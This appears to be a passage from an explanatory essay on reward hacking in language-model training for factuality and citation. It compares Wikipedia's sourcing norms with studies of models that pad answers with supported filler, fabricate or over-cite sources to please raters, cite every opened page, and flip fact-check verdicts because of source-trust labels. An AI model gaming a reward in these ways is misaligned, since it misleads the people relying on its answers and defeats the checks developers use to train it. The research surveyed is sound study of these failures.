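The reward clearly gives credit for filler, but it is less clear that training with it produced more filler. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained a supported but irrelevant claim, the lowest share among the methods that wrote at length. Removing credit for such claims lowered precision on biographies by about 4 points for FactGRPO and about 7 for the original model. On the other long answers, the drop was larger for FactGRPO, at about 15 points compared with 13 for the original model. The original model already padded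 its answers, and 400 training steps may have been too few for the reward to increase the padding much.

### The same biographies checked against Wikipedia

Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies again, using only the subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia as evidence. They kept the same model to write the claims and the same program to judge them. Precision fell by about 20 percentage points for every method that produced long biographies, including a drop from 35.1% to 14.0% for the original model. The web supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did, and many others.

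The ranking changed too. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the original model in the web check but above it in the Wikipedia check, where FactGRPO's lead was significant. KnowRL scored significantly below the original in both checks. A developer who used Wikipedia as the reference could therefore report an improvement that did not appear in the web check.

In training, the choice of evidence would also affect what the model learned to write. If a true detail about someone's career is missing from their Wikipedia article, a reward based on that article scores it the same as an invented one. The model would score higher by leaving out such details and keeping to what Wikipedia covers. The web check has a milder version of this problem. Where the two human checkers agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels.

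### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

Many models learn from people's preferences instead of a claim-by-claim check. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and compared two answers from AI systems with web search. Answers that cited more sources tended to win. In about 800 of the conversations, the researchers also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Having more supporting citations was associated with winning (coefficient 0.29), but so was having more irrelevant ones (0.27), so voters hardly distinguished between them. Answers that cited Wikipedia were less likely to win, perhaps because its articles are often too broad for the question or too out of date for news.

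These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing a cause with an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, and some of the citations were chosen at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

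Researchers seem harder to impress with citations. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar test with questions about scientific literature, they preferred answers whose citations were relevant and attached to the right claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons and separated the variety of sources from the total number of citations. A typical increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while a typical increase in the total lowered it by 3.5 points. This is partly compatible with the *Search Arena* result, because an answer that cites ten different pages has more variety as well as more citations. But in *OmniScientist* (2025), literature reviews with more citations consistently got higher ratings, even when they barely discussed the works they cited.

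A model trained on such votes could learn to add citations whether or not they support anything. WebGPT's developers worried about a related problem, that a model would pick sources its raters found convincing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for signs of this in twelve open models, comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Each model answered 900 questions about law, medicine and science. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models. A prompt that asked only for a longer answer produced a rate 28 points lower, so length doesn't explain most of the problem.

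In the base models the share fell from 9% to under 1%, but they rarely cited anything, so the drop doesn't mean they were more careful. Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model based on surface features of the citations, not on whether the works existed. It chose the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because those answers had more citations.

Naboulsi's conclusion on whether the reward is responsible for the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. A model that has learned to follow instructions may invent two citations because someone asked for two. Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase fabrication most on obscure works, where a model is least likely to know a real citation, but this did not happen. Showing that the reward is responsible would require changing it during training and comparing the results.

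### Rewarding citations directly

The obvious remedy is to reward a citation only if the cited page supports the claim. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Suppose a question asks where the architect of a certain opera house was born. An LLM first breaks the question into statements to establish, such as who designed the building. The agent gets credit for a statement if its answer names the people and places involved, the cited pages support the statement, and the statement connects to the final answer. If the final answer is right, the agent gets 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for the credited statements; otherwise it gets nothing.

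On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, the larger of the two models answered 20.5% of questions correctly before either kind of training, 24.8% after this training, and 18.9% after training that rewarded only the final answer. Checking citations therefore did not reduce accuracy, and probably improved it.

The researchers expected agents to game this reward as well, so they counted at most 20 cited pages per answer. Otherwise an agent could cite every page it had opened in case some were relevant. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and subtracts points for irrelevant citations. A penalty can discourage the padding that a cap still allows, but only if the judge can recognize an irrelevant page.

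Both rewards are also looser than Wikipedia's sourcing rule. Zhang and colleagues' judge reads all the cited pages together, so an agent can attach a page to the wrong sentence and still get full credit. The judge also doesn't rate the pages, so a tabloid counts as much as a journal. Part of the reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) checks each cited claim against a passage from its source, but its judge may call a claim "partially supported" even if a small part of it contradicts the passage. A sentence with one wrong date could qualify, whereas raters applying Attributable to Identified Sources would fail it. Formatting and structure make up 40% of DEEPRUBRIC's citation reward.

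### Agents that follow the label

A developer could include source ratings, as Wikipedia's editors do, but the model might then learn to follow the rating and pay less attention to the evidence. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, September 2026) tested this on 1,584 claims, each with several pieces of evidence and a trust label for each source.

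The labels came from a hand-made list of about 150 websites, then from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of about 6,100 more, and finally from a rule for government and university addresses. Peer-reviewed journals and wire services were "high", mainstream news "medium", and tabloids and social media "low". Any other site was "unknown".

The researchers had each model decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the evidence's wording and asked again. They measured how often the verdict changed, counting only cases where the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap. In their view, a label should affect a model's confidence and its decision to keep searching, but not its verdict.

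Confidence and searching nearly always changed in the intended direction, but verdicts changed too. For example, a model judged that the evidence supported a claim that mourners had not practiced social distancing at John Lewis's funeral. After the researchers changed the label on one Facebook post from "low" to "high", the model judged that the evidence refuted the claim. It was 95% confident both times. The second verdict happened to be correct, but the model had no new evidence for it.

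The table shows the results of the main test. "Trained" means Su and colleagues rewarded the model for correct verdicts and for citing the right evidence. Veri-R1 is a fact-checking model that other researchers trained.

| Model | Verdicts that changed | Between "supports" and "refutes" | To or from "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
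| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% |

Training made the larger Qwen model more sensitive to labels in all six of the study's test settings, although the labels were not part of the reward. The training data may have contributed, because every training claim with a low-trust source was false. But a model that had learned "low trust means false" should have switched to "refutes" more often. The increase in sensitivity came entirely from switches to or from "not enough information".

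Whether those switches are mistakes depends on the rule. A Wikipedia editor whose only source turned out to be deprecated would usually be right to leave the claim out. By that standard, only complete reversals are clearly wrong, and training made them less common in the larger model. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a system that sends doubtful claims to human fact-checkers could reasonably accept the other switches.

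One attempted remedy, telling the models not to let labels decide the verdict, raised the number of verdict changes in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the same prompt advised caution when only low-trust sources were available. Extra rewards for handling trust sensibly made no clear difference in the main test, and neither did a reward for giving the same correct verdict before and after the swap.

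The most successful remedy trained the model on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded it for giving the same verdict both times. For the smaller model, this reduced the share of verdicts that changed from 8.9% to 7.8% in the main test without lowering accuracy. It also helped when the researchers removed the labels altogether, a case the model had not seen in training. The method had no detectable effect on the larger model, and none of the remedies significantly reduced complete reversals.

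### What stops an editor, and what stops a model

A Wikipedia editor can object to a padded article on its talk page, even if every sentence has a source. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a similar check during training. A language model searches groups of answers for serious flaws that the higher-scoring answers share and the lower-scoring ones lack, and the training process then penalizes those flaws. This comparison could catch a habit that has just begun to raise scores. It would miss a habit that all the answers share, as padding might have been in Amatya and colleagues' test, where the original model already padded its biographies.

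Wikipedia editors can also undo a bad edit and keep the good ones. A developer can return to an earlier saved version of a model, but loses whatever else the model has learned since. More often, developers change the reward and train again, and the model may then exploit another gap in the reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for writing critiques that matched people's critiques. The model wrote far too many critiques, so they switched to a score that also penalized unmatched ones. After longer training, it began repeating the same critiques, and the researchers had to tell the judge to check for repetition.

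Wikipedia can block an editor who keeps gaming the rules, which gives most people who want to keep editing a reason not to. A penalty in training only lowers the score, so a model can still score higher by gaming the rules if the gain exceeds the penalty. Wikipedia's editors can also decide that someone has followed a rule but missed its point, while the judge in training applies the rule as written to thousands of answers before a person reads any.

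As Su and colleagues did, developers can give a model the same claim twice with only the label changed and see whether its verdict depends on the evidence. Wikipedia can't run this check on its editors, because they would remember the first version.
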